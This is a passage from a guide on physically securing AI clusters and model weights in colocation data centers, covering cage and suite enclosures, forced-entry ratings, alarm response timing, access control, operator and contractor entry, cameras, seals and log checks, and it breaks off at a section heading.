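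Operators can close these gaps, but they don't always do so as standard. Equinix's *Private Cage with kVA-Based Power*, an older version of its cage specification, lists mesh under the raised floor and a mesh roof as optional extras. The current version mentions only "enhanced security options", which customers order as custom work. A tenant that wants a roof and under-floor mesh should name both in its order.

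### How cooling and fire rules limit the enclosure

Servers draw in cold air at the front and blow out hot air at the back. Operators arrange racks in rows so that the fronts face a cold aisle and the backs face a hot one. They then use doors, panels and ceilings to keep the hot and cold air from mixing, a practice called aisle containment.

Equinix requires aisle containment in every new deployment from the first day. The tenant's aisles must have self-closing doors, panels in any gaps, and cage walls blocked up to at least the height of the cabinets. The panels also hide much of the equipment from passers-by, which is useful, but they are meant to hold back air, and a tenant shouldn't rely on them to stop someone with tools.

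Cold aisles must also have drop-out ceilings where local regulations allow them without changes to the fire suppression system. A drop-out ceiling has lightweight panels that fall away in a fire so that sprinkler water can reach the racks. Because the panels are designed to fall away, they won't stop someone from climbing in from above.

A mesh roof makes a cage harder to get into and lets through water or gas from the fire suppression system, but it has to be cut around overhead power and network cables. MH-USA's *Data Center Cage Design*, a supplier's guide, describes power lines running above the cages, with connections dropping into each one, and trays of network cable beside them. Each opening in the roof should be too small for a person to get through. A solid roof would probably need its own sprinklers and smoke detectors underneath. The Singapore Police Force tells building owners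 to consult the fire authorities early, which is sensible anywhere because the requirements depend on local rules and the suppression system already in the hall.

A suite's walls also have gaps, because the room needs openings for air, pipes and cables. Some ducts are large enough for a person to fit through. NPSA recommends grilles on those, and mesh over smaller ducts that an insider could use to pass something out of the secure area. The Singapore Police Force asks for steel bars on openings of 620 square centimetres (roughly 25 by 25 centimetres) or more.

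Tate's *Engineering security and airflow into every data centre* argues that mesh is better than solid partitions, partly because it lets air circulate. Tate sells mesh, but the point is fair for air-cooled halls. A solid wall obstructs much less of the cooling for liquid-cooled racks, because water carries away most of their heat.

### What a security rating means

Laboratories can test how long a barrier resists an attack. The best-known British standard is BRE Global's *LPS 1175* (2020), which covers fences, walls, doors, cabinets and enclosures. Each rating has a letter from A to H for the tools and number of attackers, and a number for the minutes the product resisted them. A product rated C5 resisted one person using category C tools for five minutes.

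| Letter | Attackers | Tools per person | Kind of attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | Up to 2.5 kg | Opportunist with tools that are easy to hide |
| C | 1 | Up to 10 kg | Deliberate break-in at well-protected premises |
| D | 1 | Up to 20 kg | Experienced attempt at forced entry |
| F | 2 | Up to 25 kg | Professional attempt on a higher-value store |
| H | 2 | Up to 25 kg | Extreme means, short of vehicles, firearms and explosives |

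The letter in the rating matters as much as the number. A ten-minute result against one person with pocket tools is a poor guide to how long the same wall would last against two people with powered saws. A tenant should choose the letter based on the attacker it has in mind, then the number based on the guards' response time.

An intruder who doesn't know a product's weak points would normally take longer than its rated time, because BRE Global's testers study the drawings first and choose the methods they think will defeat it fastest. The clock also runs only while they are using a tool, so a test with five minutes of working time can last up to 20 minutes with rests and tool changes. An intruder who had practised on the same product might not take longer than the rated time.

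For a cage, the limits of the test are important:

- The usual test is whether a block about the size of a slim person's body, 400 by 225 millimetres, can pass through. A rated mesh can therefore still let in a cable or a camera.
- BRE Global doesn't test climbing over a free-standing barrier or tunnelling under it, which are the two gaps that an ordinary cage leaves open.
- Free-standing barriers must be at least 2.4 metres high for a five-minute rating. For ten minutes they need 2.8 metres and a topping, so an open cage of Tate's standard height wouldn't qualify.
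- BRE Global assumes that the surrounding structure is at least as strong as the product. A rated door in a plasterboard partition is only as good as the plasterboard.

The European standard, EN 1627, sorts products into six resistance classes, from RC1 to RC6. It covers doors, windows, grilles and shutters but not walls or roofs, according to BSI's *Pedestrian doorsets, windows, curtain walling, grilles and shutters* (2021), the British edition. The rating of an "RC4 suite" may therefore apply only to its door. The British committee voted against the 2021 version because it thought the tests were hard to repeat and missed some attacks on locks. BSI had to publish it anyway because it is a member of the European standards body.

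American buyers may see ratings from other standards. ASTM F3038 rates products for 5 to 60 minutes of resistance against up to six people with hand tools, while UL 608 covers vault doors and modular steel panels, with ratings from 15 minutes to two hours. The Singapore Police Force warns against converting ratings between standards, because a door that lasts five minutes under one may not last five minutes under another. BRE's *Assuring protection against forced entry* describes LPS 1673, a companion to LPS 1175 for violent attacks.

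Ordinary cages don't seem to carry a resistance rating. Equinix lists its mesh size and wire thickness but no resistance time, and Tate's data sheet doesn't give a resistance time either. These cages may well resist a casual attempt to break in, but a tenant has no tested figure to use in a calculation.

Technocover sells mesh cages with LPS 1175 ratings 3 and 4, which correspond to C5 and D10 on the current scale, and can supply them with ceiling panels and high-security gates. A tenant can check a supplier's claim in the certification body's online list. It should also ask how the installer will deal with cable trays and ducts, because altering a certified product can void the certificate.

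The same questions apply to solid walls. The Singapore Police Force considers drywall, gypsum and even masonry vulnerable to tools, and recommends reinforced concrete at least 150 millimetres thick around critical rooms. Few tenants can ask for that in an existing building. A more practical option is to reinforce a weak wall with expanded metal mesh at least 4.5 millimetres thick, with openings no larger than 22 by 57 millimetres. This mesh is heavier and has smaller openings than the mesh of an Equinix cage, so a suite with unreinforced partition walls could be weaker than a good cage.

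### Delay, detection and response time

A wall can only delay an intruder, and the delay is useful only if someone detects the intruder and arrives before the intruder has finished. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory that works on protecting nuclear sites, teaches this principle.

Any delay before the alarm is wasted, because nobody is on the way yet. If the alarm sounds at time *A*, the intruder finishes at time *F*, and the response time is *R*, the guards arrive in time only if:

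*F* − *A* > *R*

The defender can therefore raise the alarm earlier, slow the intruder down or shorten the response. Response time includes the minutes control room staff spend deciding whether the alarm is real, which are easy to overlook when an operator quotes its guards' walking time.

Suppose guards reach the enclosure eight minutes after an alarm, and an intruder needs one minute to get through ordinary mesh or ten minutes to get through a wall rated to resist the attack for that long. The intruder would then need another three minutes to open a server and remove its drives.

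| Barrier and alarm | Time left after the alarm | Result with an 8-minute response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mesh, alarm when the attack begins | 1 + 3 = 4 minutes | Guards arrive 4 minutes too late |
| Rated wall, alarm when the attack begins | 10 + 3 = 13 minutes | Guards arrive with 5 minutes to spare |
| Mesh, alarm only once the intruder is inside | 3 minutes | Guards arrive 5 minutes too late |
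| Rated wall, alarm only once the intruder is inside | 3 minutes | Guards arrive 5 minutes too late |

The rated wall saves the drives only if a sensor detects the attack on the wall itself. If the only alarm is a motion detector inside the room, it goes off after the intruder has broken through, so the wall's ten minutes of delay don't help. A tenant that can't replace its mesh could instead aim for a response in under four minutes, for example by posting a guard on the same floor.

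The result also depends on what the intruder wants. A saboteur may need only a few seconds inside, while someone stealing 20 servers needs much longer and has to carry them out of the building, which gives the guards another chance to stop the theft. The tenant should base the calculation on the fastest act that would cause serious harm, and use a slow response time for the guards rather than their best.

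Shared halls make early detection harder because other tenants come and go all day, which makes an alarm at the hall door useless. Detection for a caged tenant therefore usually starts at the mesh, and a cabinet tenant may get no warning until the cabinet door opens. In a private suite or hall, anyone inside without permission is already an intruder. CPNI advises tenants to treat the edge of the area they control as their perimeter, since they could first detect someone coming for their data there.

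BRE Global suggests that two layers rated at five minutes each are more likely to provide ten minutes of delay against serious tools than one layer rated at ten. This works against a burglar from the street, who has to get through both layers after the first alarm. But a neighbouring tenant's employee is allowed through the building's outer layers, so only the targeted tenant's own enclosure slows that person down.

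Every route in also has to take about the same time, since an intruder can choose the quickest. If climbing over a wall takes one minute, the wall provides only one minute of delay, even if breaking through it takes ten. The National Nuclear Security Administration's *PPS Design* (2025), US training material on protecting research reactors, lists "balanced delay" and "delay after detection" as principles.

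This calculation can fail if robbers overpower the staff, as they did in Chicago and London in 2007, because help may then be an hour away and the longest resistance time on the LPS 1175 scale is 20 minutes. A tenant should check that its alarm also rings somewhere outside the building, so that someone can call for help even if the staff can't.

### Insiders with a valid badge

An insider with a valid badge gets through a rated door as quickly as a mesh gate. Neither raises an alarm, so *A* never happens and the calculation has no starting point. A stronger wall may even help the insider slightly by hiding the work from everyone outside.

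Against a forcible attack, NPSA advises deterring, detecting and delaying the intruder. Against espionage, it advises placing barriers, access control and detection as close as possible to the asset, and concentrating on detection rather than delay, which also helps against insiders. For an AI tenant, that means focusing on the rack and the server more than the outer wall. CPNI suggests tamper-evident seals on racks and cables, regular inspection for damage, and cameras inside the racks as well as visible ones. Badges can limit who enters and door records can log it, but they can't show what an authorised person did to a server.

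The operator's staff also have routine reasons to enter. Equinix installs all the cabinets in a private cage, even those that the tenant buys elsewhere. It also carries out unannounced airflow audits, for which it asks for access to the cage. If it finds a missing panel, it sends the tenant photographs unless the tenant has a strict no-photo policy. If the tenant doesn't fix the problem or ask for more time, Equinix's technicians eventually do the work at the tenant's expense. A tenant with sensitive equipment should adopt a no-photo policy, and keep its panels in order so that technicians have less reason to enter.

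### Why large AI clusters outgrow cages

AI companies often end up in suites and halls mainly because they need more power than a typical cage provides, rather than for added security.

Equinix's sample cage has ten cabinet positions and a power limit of 45 kVA, an average of 4.5 kVA per position. For most servers, one kVA of electrical load is close to one kilowatt. Epoch AI's estimates for the Denton site work out to about one kilowatt of power for computing equipment per H100-equivalent chip. At that rate, the sample cage could run about 43 such chips.

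A single modern AI rack needs more than that. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a liquid-cooled rack with 72 GPUs, draws about 120 kilowatts, and newer designs draw more. Taking 120 kilowatts as a round figure:

- One rack would use the power of 2.7 sample cages (120 ÷ 45).
- At 4.5 kVA per position, it would use the allowance of about 27 positions (120 ÷ 4.5), or more than 500 square feet of cage.
- A cluster of 16,000 GPUs would fill about 222 such racks and draw about 27 megawatts, the allowance of nearly 6,000 positions.

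Equinix offers different densities in different buildings, so the sample cage is only one example. But the tenant can't simply put one powerful rack in a cage and leave the other nine positions empty. Equinix rates every cabinet for the power it may draw and the cooling it needs, and the combined ratings may not exceed the cage's limit. The universal power strip in Equinix's draft catalogue delivers at most 23 kilowatts, so a 120-kilowatt rack would need six of them, not counting backups.

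Heat is the other constraint. Nearly all the electricity that goes into a server comes out as heat, and air can't easily remove 120 kilowatts from one rack. The operator has to pipe in liquid and install pumps and heat exchangers. This makes more sense for a whole room than for one cage in a hall full of ordinary servers. Equinix's *Large Footprint Colocation* describes suites and halls that can take both air-cooled and liquid-cooled equipment.

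A tenant with a few hot racks can sometimes stay in a cage, for example by using Digital Realty's high-density product. A cage may therefore be able to house a small inference cluster and its valuable model weights.

Larger clusters are separated from other tenants mostly because they take a whole hall for its power. The hall's walls may not have been designed to resist an intruder, and liquid cooling adds pipes that pass through them and equipment that needs maintenance. CPNI suggests asking whether building equipment stands outside the data hall, so that fewer technicians need to enter. A tenant that takes a hall for its power should check the walls, ceiling and openings as carefully as one that takes a suite for security.

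### Which enclosure to take

A locked cabinet in a shared room is hard to justify for a cluster that holds valuable weights. The realistic options for a small cluster are a cage with its gaps closed or a suite, and the suite is better only if its walls and ceiling are sound. Large clusters normally need a suite or hall anyway.

| Choice | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | When to take it |
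| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Locked cabinet | Small, quick to set up, and enough to prevent mistakes | Strangers can stand at the lock, and cables may run outside it | Test machines and equipment that holds no valuable weights |
| Standard mesh cage | Keeps strangers away from the cabinets and lets air through | Open to view, often open above and below, with no published resistance time | A few air-cooled servers with modest secrets |
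| Cage with a roof, under-floor mesh and rated panels | A tested resistance time and no easy way around the walls | Still visible unless screened, and harder to fit around cables and sprinklers | A small cluster with valuable weights, where no sound suite is available |
| Walled suite | Blocks the view, and anyone inside without permission is clearly an intruder | Walls may be weak or stop at a false ceiling, and they also hide insiders | A small or medium cluster with valuable weights, once the tenant has checked the walls |
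| Whole hall | Megawatts of power, liquid cooling and no other tenant in the room | More openings and maintenance staff, and a wall that may not be built for security | Large clusters, usually for the power first |

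## Deciding who can open the door

Walls don't stop someone with a valid badge, so the tenant has to decide whose badges should work and how it would detect misuse by those people. NPSA's *Data Centre Security*, a 2022 summary for senior managers, suggests that tenants discuss adding their own means of detection at the rack, room or hall. How much a tenant can add depends on the operator's rules and the type of enclosure.

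### Who runs the lock

At Equinix, the card reader or biometric scanner on a private cage's door is part of the company's access system. Equinix staff maintain that system, which stores the tenant's access list and the record of who has entered, so a dishonest employee with the right privileges could perhaps add a name to the list or delete a visit from the record.

Most changes to this arrangement require a custom order. According to Equinix's *Physical Security for Installs and Deployments*, the company reviews each request and usually approves it with conditions, which the tenant has to accept before work starts.

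A tenant can add its own access devices to the door. These devices can't open the door on their own or override Equinix's system, so they either keep a separate record of who passes or work with Equinix's reader. A tenant that installs a card reader must give Equinix two cards. Equinix doesn't allow tenants' biometric devices in this arrangement, presumably because its staff can't share a fingerprint between shifts as they can a card.

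With the two cards, the tenant's log might show that an Equinix card opened the cage at 3 a.m., but not who used it. The tenant should ask Equinix to record who takes the cards, or compare its log with Equinix's, which should name the person.

The tenant can also ask Equinix to remove its devices so that only the tenant's system controls the door. The tenant is then responsible for everyone who enters, and for the consequences if someone can't get in quickly enough. Equinix keeps the right to enter in an emergency, so the two companies should agree beforehand how Equinix staff would open the door and how they would notify the tenant.

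| Arrangement | Who can open the door | Who keeps the entry records | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's system | The tenant's list and the operator's staff | The operator | One insider might be able to change both the list and the records |
| Tenant's devices added | The same people, with a second reader at the door | Both companies | Shared cards don't identify the operator's employee |
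| Tenant's system alone | The tenant's list, and the operator in an emergency | The tenant | Someone at the tenant has to be available at all hours |

CPNI suggests that tenants with their own suite or hall consider an independent access system, which gives them the most control. It also mentions locks that store their own record of openings. These need no supporting infrastructure, so they might suit a smaller tenant. For access systems, CPNI recommends two-factor authentication, such as a card plus a PIN, so that a stolen card won't open the door by itself.

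For a cage or small suite, adding the tenant's reader to the operator's is probably the better choice, because an insider would then have to alter records at two companies to hide a visit. It makes more sense for the tenant to control the door alone when it has a whole hall, where it may have its own guards on duty around the clock.

Inside a private cage, the tenant can also put its own access system on the cabinets, again with Equinix's approval. An AI tenant should consider this first, because a technician who enters the cage to change a light would still be unable to open a server cabinet without the tenant's help.

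### Two people at the door

Under Equinix's two-person rule, also a custom order, the door opens only if two people with access present their credentials within a set time. The rule is meant to stop a lone insider, such as a technician who might take a drive if nobody else were in the room. It won't stop two people working together, and the second person could badge in and then leave. The tenant should ask whether one of the two must be its own employee, and check that both stayed.

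Equinix sells two kinds of exit reader that help with that check. A "procedural" reader records people as they leave but doesn't control the lock, so anyone can leave without using it. A "functional" reader keeps the door locked until people badge out, so for safety it also needs an emergency release and a connection to the fire alarm.

CPNI also recommends anti-pass-back, a setting that makes the system reject a badge that was used to enter but not yet to leave. This stops a colleague outside from getting in on a badge passed back to them. Anti-pass-back works best with a functional reader, because with a procedural one the system would lock out anyone who forgot to badge out.

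A fire alarm or power cut may release an electric lock, and people could then come and go without leaving a record. CPNI advises tenants to agree in advance what the operator will do in either case. After an alarm, the tenant should inspect the room even if the log shows no entries.

### Less choice for a cabinet in a shared room

At Equinix, a tenant with a locked cabinet in a shared room can't install its own access system. The only alternative to the usual combination lock is a card-and-PIN reader that Equinix manages, which the tenant has to order specially. The reader isn't available with Secure Cabinet Express, a preconfigured product.

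Other operators offer somewhat different locks. Summit's *Colocation Service Description* (2025) lists combination or key locks on the front and rear of its cabinets, with biometric locks for an extra fee. Cologix, a North American operator, may also offer biometrics at extra cost, but its *Policies and Procedures* (2023) requires written approval for any lock or camera that a tenant brings.

The card reader is worth ordering where available. A shared combination doesn't identify the person who used it, and anyone who knows it can get in until somebody changes it. With a reader, the tenant can match each opening to a card and cancel one person's access without affecting anyone else's.

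Even then, a cabinet tenant may not be able to find out who else was in the room. *Access Policies & Rules*, from the American operator CoreSite, lets tenants see when people entered their own space, but not the history for an entire computer room unless they license all of it. The limit protects other tenants' privacy. A cabinet tenant who finds scratches around its lock would therefore have to ask the operator to check the room's records, and rely on the answer.

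### Cameras

Equinix installs one camera inside each private cage, pointing at the door. It records continuously, and how long Equinix keeps the recordings depends on the building. This camera can show who came in but may not show which server they opened. For an extra charge, Equinix can add cameras that cover every row, particular cabinets or the panel where the network cables arrive.

Tenants can also install their own cameras if Equinix approves them. The cameras may film only the tenant's space, and they can't record sound or have analogue pan, tilt and zoom. Equinix won't manage these cameras or record their footage, so the tenant needs its own recorder, preferably out of reach of anyone in the cage.

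The operator's staff can also see into the cage through the standard camera. A tenant that doesn't want this can pay Equinix to move that camera outside the door, and can install its own camera inside. The operator can then still see who enters, but not what they do in the cage, which only the tenant can see. If the two recordings don't match, the tenant has a reason to investigate.

In shared rooms, Equinix's cameras cover the entrances and aisles. A cabinet tenant can order another for the inside of its cabinet, pointed straight down to show anyone who reaches in. This camera takes up the top four rack units, nearly a tenth of a 42-unit cabinet, but it may be the only one with a clear view of the servers.

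Tenants should ask how many days the operator keeps camera footage, and review their door logs at shorter intervals. If the operator keeps footage for 30 days and the tenant reviews the log every 90, about two-thirds of the entries will have no footage left to check against.

CPNI warns that an attacker could compromise a camera system through its network connection. The cameras' cables can also pick up signals from data cables running beside them, so the tenant should keep the two apart or use fibre.

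### When the operator's people come in

The tenant's access list doesn't restrict the operator's staff. Equinix's customer notice *Other operational changes* (2026) reserves the company's right to enter cages and cabinets without asking, both to carry out orders and to do routine maintenance such as testing the fire system. The notice doesn't list the sites where this applies, so tenants would need to ask about their own site. 365 Data Centers' *Policies & Procedures* gives that company a similar right to enter a customer's space to install or maintain the building's infrastructure.

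Cologix may also remove, without notice, any disconnected equipment a tenant leaves in its cage or suite. A disconnected server may still have model weights on its drives, so an AI tenant should take out or erase the drives straight away.

According to Equinix's *Space Restrictions*, a tenant can limit routine entry through an order that governs when and how the operator's staff and contractors may enter. The tenant can close the space during certain hours or for a particular event. It can also require notice, a valid ticket or its approval before each entry.

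Of the options practical for everyday use, approving each entry gives the tenant the most control, but it can slow repairs. The tenant has to name a contact who can answer at any hour, and Equinix's time limit for finishing a job doesn't start until the tenant lets Equinix staff in. Requiring a ticket is easier to manage and still gives the tenant a document to compare with each log entry.

A new restriction may not take effect for up to five days, so the tenant should order it before valuable equipment arrives. The tenant can then confirm the setting in Equinix's inventory report, which lists the type of restriction on each cabinet. Restrictions don't apply to the tenant's own employees and contractors.

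In an emergency, Equinix's staff enter a restricted space immediately and tell the tenant afterwards. Requests from law enforcement also override any restriction. The men who robbed the London data center in 2007 were dressed as police officers, so tenants have reason to ask how the operator's staff would check a police officer's identity and whether they would phone the tenant.

Equinix promises to call or email its US federal customers within 24 hours of discovering that someone has entered, or tried to enter, their space without permission. Because the deadline runs from discovery, tenants get no notice of an entry that goes undetected.

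The tenant has time to send someone to watch planned maintenance. Under the same contract, Equinix aims to give at least 30 days' notice of scheduled work and three days' notice of repairs that can wait. It may use contractors for any of its duties, though it remains responsible for what they do.

Centersquare's *Data Center Work Rules* (2024) is a useful model for the rules a tenant might want these contractors to follow. It requires a ticket before anyone enters an occupied cage, and only Centersquare staff may unlock the cage for a contractor with temporary access. The contractor may do only the work on the ticket, must keep the cage locked while working, and can't remove anything without approval from Centersquare's contact person.

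Tenants also need to watch their own contractors. According to Equinix's *Scheduling a Work Visit*, the company offers to walk visitors to the tenant's space and open it at no charge, but the tenant must place a separate paid order if it wants someone to stay and supervise. For repairs to servers that hold model weights, the tenant should pay for supervision or, better, send an employee who understands the work.

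### Remote hands

An outsider could pretend to be the tenant and ask a remote hands technician to unplug a server or remove a drive. To prevent that, Cologix no longer accepts remote hands requests by email. It takes them through its customer portal, or by phone after calling the person back on the number in its records.

The tenant should also decide what technicians may do. Cologix's technicians can restart equipment, swap removable media such as tapes, and type commands at a console already connected to the server. At some sites, they can also connect a computer to the tenant's equipment and let the tenant control it remotely. They may not connect a Cologix device to the tenant's network. A tenant with valuable model weights should forbid technicians to type commands and let them remove a drive only while one of its own employees watches, at least by camera.

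Phones and laptops are another way to carry data out. CPNI suggests keeping a register of approved devices and providing lockers where people leave their phones before entering a sensitive area. A tenant can apply these rules in its own space even if the operator has none. For safety, a technician may need a replacement phone without a camera.

Equinix's contract limits its liability for a remote-hands job to the fee for that job, unless the law forbids this. If a technician ruins an expensive AI server, the tenant might recover only the price of the visit from Equinix. The tenant should check whether its own insurance covers the rest.

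### Keys

Many cabinets and cages still open with a metal key. Cologix gives each tenant two sets of keys if the lock requires them, and offers to store them on site. CoreSite provides one key and charges for extra copies. Centersquare doesn't let the keys it issues leave the building, and Microsoft keeps the keys to its own data centers in a security operations center.

The operator may also have a spare key, or a master key that opens several tenants' cabinets. A key works for anyone who holds it, and the log won't show who used it. The tenant should ask how many copies exist, who has them, and whether people sign for them. It should also have the keys counted regularly, and have the lock changed if one goes missing. With a combination lock, the tenant should change the code whenever someone who knows it leaves.

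### Keeping the access list short

Administrators can easily give people more access than they need. According to Equinix's *IBX Access Permissions* (IBX is the company's name for its data centers), the portal automatically selects "Full" access when an administrator switches on access to a building for someone who had none. "Full" access covers every cage and cabinet the tenant has there, including any added later, and lets the person bring guests and remove equipment. The administrator has to narrow it by hand, and can also set an end date for access to particular cages and cabinets.

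Contractors should get temporary access wherever possible. A work visit at Equinix can last up to 14 days, and short-term access at CoreSite can last up to 90 days.

At CoreSite, administrators can create other administrators, and anyone with permission to edit access requests can let people in. A reseller's customers can also get permission to let people into the space they use. An AI company that rents through a cloud provider should therefore find out who at each company can grant access. An administrator's stolen password would be useful to an intruder. CoreSite offers two-factor login, but an administrator has to turn it on.

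CoreSite keeps a separate account for each site, so a tenant with space in several buildings has to revoke a former employee's access in every one. At CoreSite's 624 South Grand site in Los Angeles, visitors also need a card from GI Partners, which controls the building's entrance and issues permanent badges that last a year. CoreSite recommends checking the list of people with long-term access every quarter, but a tenant should remove anyone who leaves the company on the day they leave.

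Operators also switch off unused badges, but some wait much longer than others. CoreSite and 365 Data Centers do so after 90 days, while Cologix can choose to do so after 12 months. Equinix's *Entering and Exiting an IBX* gives a limit of 365 days without checking in at any Equinix data center.

Equinix has been inconsistent about this limit, though. Its permissions guide also included the rule in January 2026, but no longer did by November. Under the current version, access stays active until the tenant's administrator revokes it, so a tenant should assume that Equinix won't remove anyone automatically.

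CoreSite's rule would disable an unused badge 275 days sooner than Equinix's 365-day rule, but the badge is easier to reactivate. A person still on the tenant's list only has to show a government ID at CoreSite's security desk, while at Equinix one of the tenant's administrators has to restore access. Neither rule disables the badge of a former employee who keeps visiting, because each visit restarts the count.

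### Seals and inspection

A tamper-evident seal breaks or changes visibly when someone opens whatever it is attached to. The seals CPNI recommends are too weak to keep anyone out, but they can reveal that someone used a spare key or opened a cabinet during an approved visit.

Seals should have unique numbers, and the tenant should keep the list where technicians and the operator's staff can't change it. Otherwise an insider could replace a broken seal and add the new number to the list. After a legitimate repair, the tenant should fit a new seal and record why.

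Checking seals regularly is practical even for a large cluster. If each of the 222 racks in the earlier 16,000-GPU example has a front and a rear door, the tenant needs 444 seals. At ten seconds each, one person could check them all in about 74 minutes, plus walking time. The same person can also look for damaged locks, unfamiliar devices and cables that have moved.

### How each control can fail

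| Control | Who it stops or reveals | How a failure would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Card and PIN | A neighbour or outsider with a stolen card | An entry while the badge's owner was somewhere else |
| Two-person rule | An employee or technician acting alone | Two badges at the door, but one person on camera |
| Exit reader | Someone who stays longer than the job needs | An entry with no exit |
| Tenant's locks on cabinets | Maintenance crews and operator's staff inside the cage | An open cabinet with no entry in the tenant's log |
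| Cameras | Anyone who handles the wrong equipment | Missing footage or a blocked view |
| Space restriction | The operator's staff and contractors on routine visits | An operator's badge in the log without a ticket or approval |
| Call-back before remote hands | An outsider posing as the tenant | A bill for work that nobody ordered |
| Key counts | Anyone keeping or borrowing a key without permission | A broken seal when every key seems to be in place |
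| Access-list reviews | Former employees and contractors | An entry by someone who has left |
| Seals | Anyone who secretly opens a cabinet or server | A changed part behind a seal that looks intact |

Many of these signs are easy to miss unless someone compares one record with another.

### Checking the door log against work orders

CPNI suggests that the tenant's own security team compare access logs with permits to work, the documents that authorise particular jobs. Suppose an AI tenant has a cage with readers on both sides of the door and on every cabinet. Each morning, an employee compares the previous day's log with the work orders:

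| Who entered | In | Out | Work order | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tenant's engineer | 09:04 | 10:31 | Replace two drives in cabinet 3, up to 2 hours | Matches |
| Operator's technician | 13:20 | 13:38 | Reconnect a cable in cabinet 5, about 20 minutes | Matches |
| Maintenance contractor, let in by the operator | 21:02 | 21:49 | Test a smoke detector, 15 minutes | 32 minutes longer than planned |

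The contractor had a valid ticket, so a check for unauthorised names would have found nothing. But the contractor spent 47 minutes on a 15-minute job, and the tenant's server records show a machine in cabinet 6 restarting at 21:31. The reader on cabinet 6 didn't record an opening, but a mechanical key would also open that door.

There may be an innocent explanation. The detector could have failed its first test, and servers sometimes crash. But someone could also have used a spare key to open the cabinet and switched off the server to install a device, as in the attacks on confidential computing.

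The tenant should take the server out of service and ask the operator to save its footage before the system records over it. The tenant can then watch its own recording, check who signed for the spare key, and compare the seal number on cabinet 6 with its list. If the contractor was on a ladder the whole time and the seal number matches, the tenant can note the explanation and put the server back into service. If the seal is different or the footage is missing, the tenant should have the server examined and replace any passwords and encryption keys stored on it.

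The employee should also look for completed work orders with no matching entry. If a technician reports finishing a job but no badge opened the door, either the work didn't happen or the technician got in without leaving a record.

The comparison is easier if both companies use the same reference number. Equinix's work visit form has spaces for the tenant's own ticket number and the work planned each day. Digital Realty asks for each visitor's name and company, whether they are a contractor, which suite or cage they need, and the dates. The tenant should also make sure its clocks agree with the operator's, since a ten-minute difference could hide a real mismatch or create a false one.

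CPNI advises tenants to ask whether the operator keeps fault and maintenance records, and whether it will share enough detail after an outage for them to spot suspicious patterns. One long visit means little, but if the same contractor had been in the cage before each of three unexplained restarts, the tenant would have good reason to inspect all three servers and ask the operator to send someone else.

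## Moving people and equipment through shared corridors and loading docks

A tenant's door log covers only its own enclosure. To get there, people cross a lobby and corridors that other tenants also use, and servers pass through a loading dock, a storeroom and often a shared unpacking room. The operator sets the rules in these spaces, but the tenant can still choose who visits, who escorts its visitors and who meets its deliveries.

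### From booking to the tenant's door

Visitors without a permanent badge normally need a booking. According to Equinix's *Visiting an IBX*, the tenant's administrator opens a work visit ticket, and the name on it must match the visitor's government-issued ID. Equinix then sends each visitor a QR code and emails all the codes to the person who placed the order, who can pass them on. It also accepts codes on paper. A code could easily reach the wrong person, so the ID check matters more than the code.

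On the day, the visitor tells security by intercom that they have arrived. They can't enter the lobby more than an hour early. They scan the code at a kiosk and show their ID to a security officer, and guards may search their bags. At some sites, an escort then takes the visitor to the space named on the ticket. At others, security enrols the visitor in the access system and issues a card, which the visitor returns at the end so security can clear it.

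For a permanent badge, security takes a photo and a biometric scan on the first visit. After that, the holder checks in at the kiosk or in a phone app and goes through the turnstiles alone. Equinix's *Platform Security* requires at least two factors, such as a card and a biometric scan, from both visitors and Equinix staff.

The rules for guests are looser. A badge holder with the right permission can sign in up to five guests at a time without booking a work visit. The guests show ID, enter their names and companies, and get a name badge that doesn't open any doors. Their host has to accompany them, but one person can't watch five people closely in a room full of servers. An AI tenant should give few people this permission and book contractors as work visitors, so there is a ticket to check against the door log.

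Visitors check out in the app, at the kiosk or at the security window. The check-out time may not show exactly when someone left the tenant's space, so an exit reader on the tenant's own door is better evidence.

Some buildings also share an entrance with the one next door. ServeTheHome's *Touring the Center of the Internet and an AI Data Center* describes SV11, an Equinix building in Silicon Valley that houses an AI cluster but has no full security checkpoint of its own. People enter through SV10, pass its guard and mantrap, and cross a bridge to SV11. SV10's guards also monitor SV11's cameras. SV11's tenants therefore depend on how well those guards handle visitors to both buildings.

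### Who walks past other tenants alone

Escort rules vary between operators and between types of badge:

| Visitor | Who goes with them |
| --- | --- |
| Equinix permanent badge holder | Nobody |
| Equinix work visitor | An escort at some sites, nobody at others |
| Equinix guest | The badge holder who signed them in |
| QTS permanent badge holder | Nobody |
| QTS temporary badge holder | A technician or guard, at least as far as the data hall |
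| Telehouse visitor with a programmed pass | Nobody, unless the tenant orders an escort |

A neighbouring tenant's own employee accompanies its visitors and may not care where they look. Other tenants shouldn't assume that a guard is watching everyone who wears a visitor badge.

The American operator QTS, in its *Data Center Rules and Regulations*, offers two kinds of paid escort: "stay" escorts, who remain with the visitor throughout, and "drop" escorts, who leave the visitor at the tenant's space. A drop escort keeps a contractor from wandering past other cages on the way in, but leaves the contractor alone with the servers they came to repair, and the tenant should ask who will escort the contractor back out.

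Telehouse, which runs five data centers on one London campus, asks tenants to email the details of each one-off visit: the visitor's name and company, the time and duration, the reason, and the areas and racks they need to reach. Its guards then program a pass with that access.

### Tailgating

Tailgating means following someone through a door without using one's own badge. CoreSite may revoke both people's access, which gives the person in front a reason not to let the other through. But people tend to hold doors for anyone pushing a heavy trolley, so a written rule probably won't stop tailgating.

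A mantrap makes tailgating harder because one door must close before the other can open. Two people could still step in together, so Security Magazine recommends extra measures to ensure that only one person enters at a time. A guard or a sensor that counts people can do this. At EdgeConneX, a data center operator, a visitor's PIN opens the front door. Visitors who have signed up for text messages then receive a second PIN that opens the inner door and expires after 60 seconds. Others may have to identify themselves to the company's control center.

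Anti-pass-back, the setting that rejects a second entry without a recorded exit, can also catch a badge holder who tailgates. If a technician follows a colleague through the first door without badging in, the system still lists the technician as outside and can refuse their badge at the next door. EdgeConneX uses a strict version that disables the PIN of anyone who skips a reader. That person then has to go back to the mantrap and call the control center.

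An intruder without a badge can't trigger this rule because they never scan anything the system could reject. They have to follow someone through every door, and only a camera, a people counter or an alert employee will detect them.

The door to its own cage or suite matters most to a tenant. Someone who tailgates into a shared hall can reach little more than a neighbour's employees can reach legitimately. The tenant can require everyone to badge in separately at its own door and post an employee there whenever it has to stay open for a delivery.

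### A server's route from the lorry to the rack

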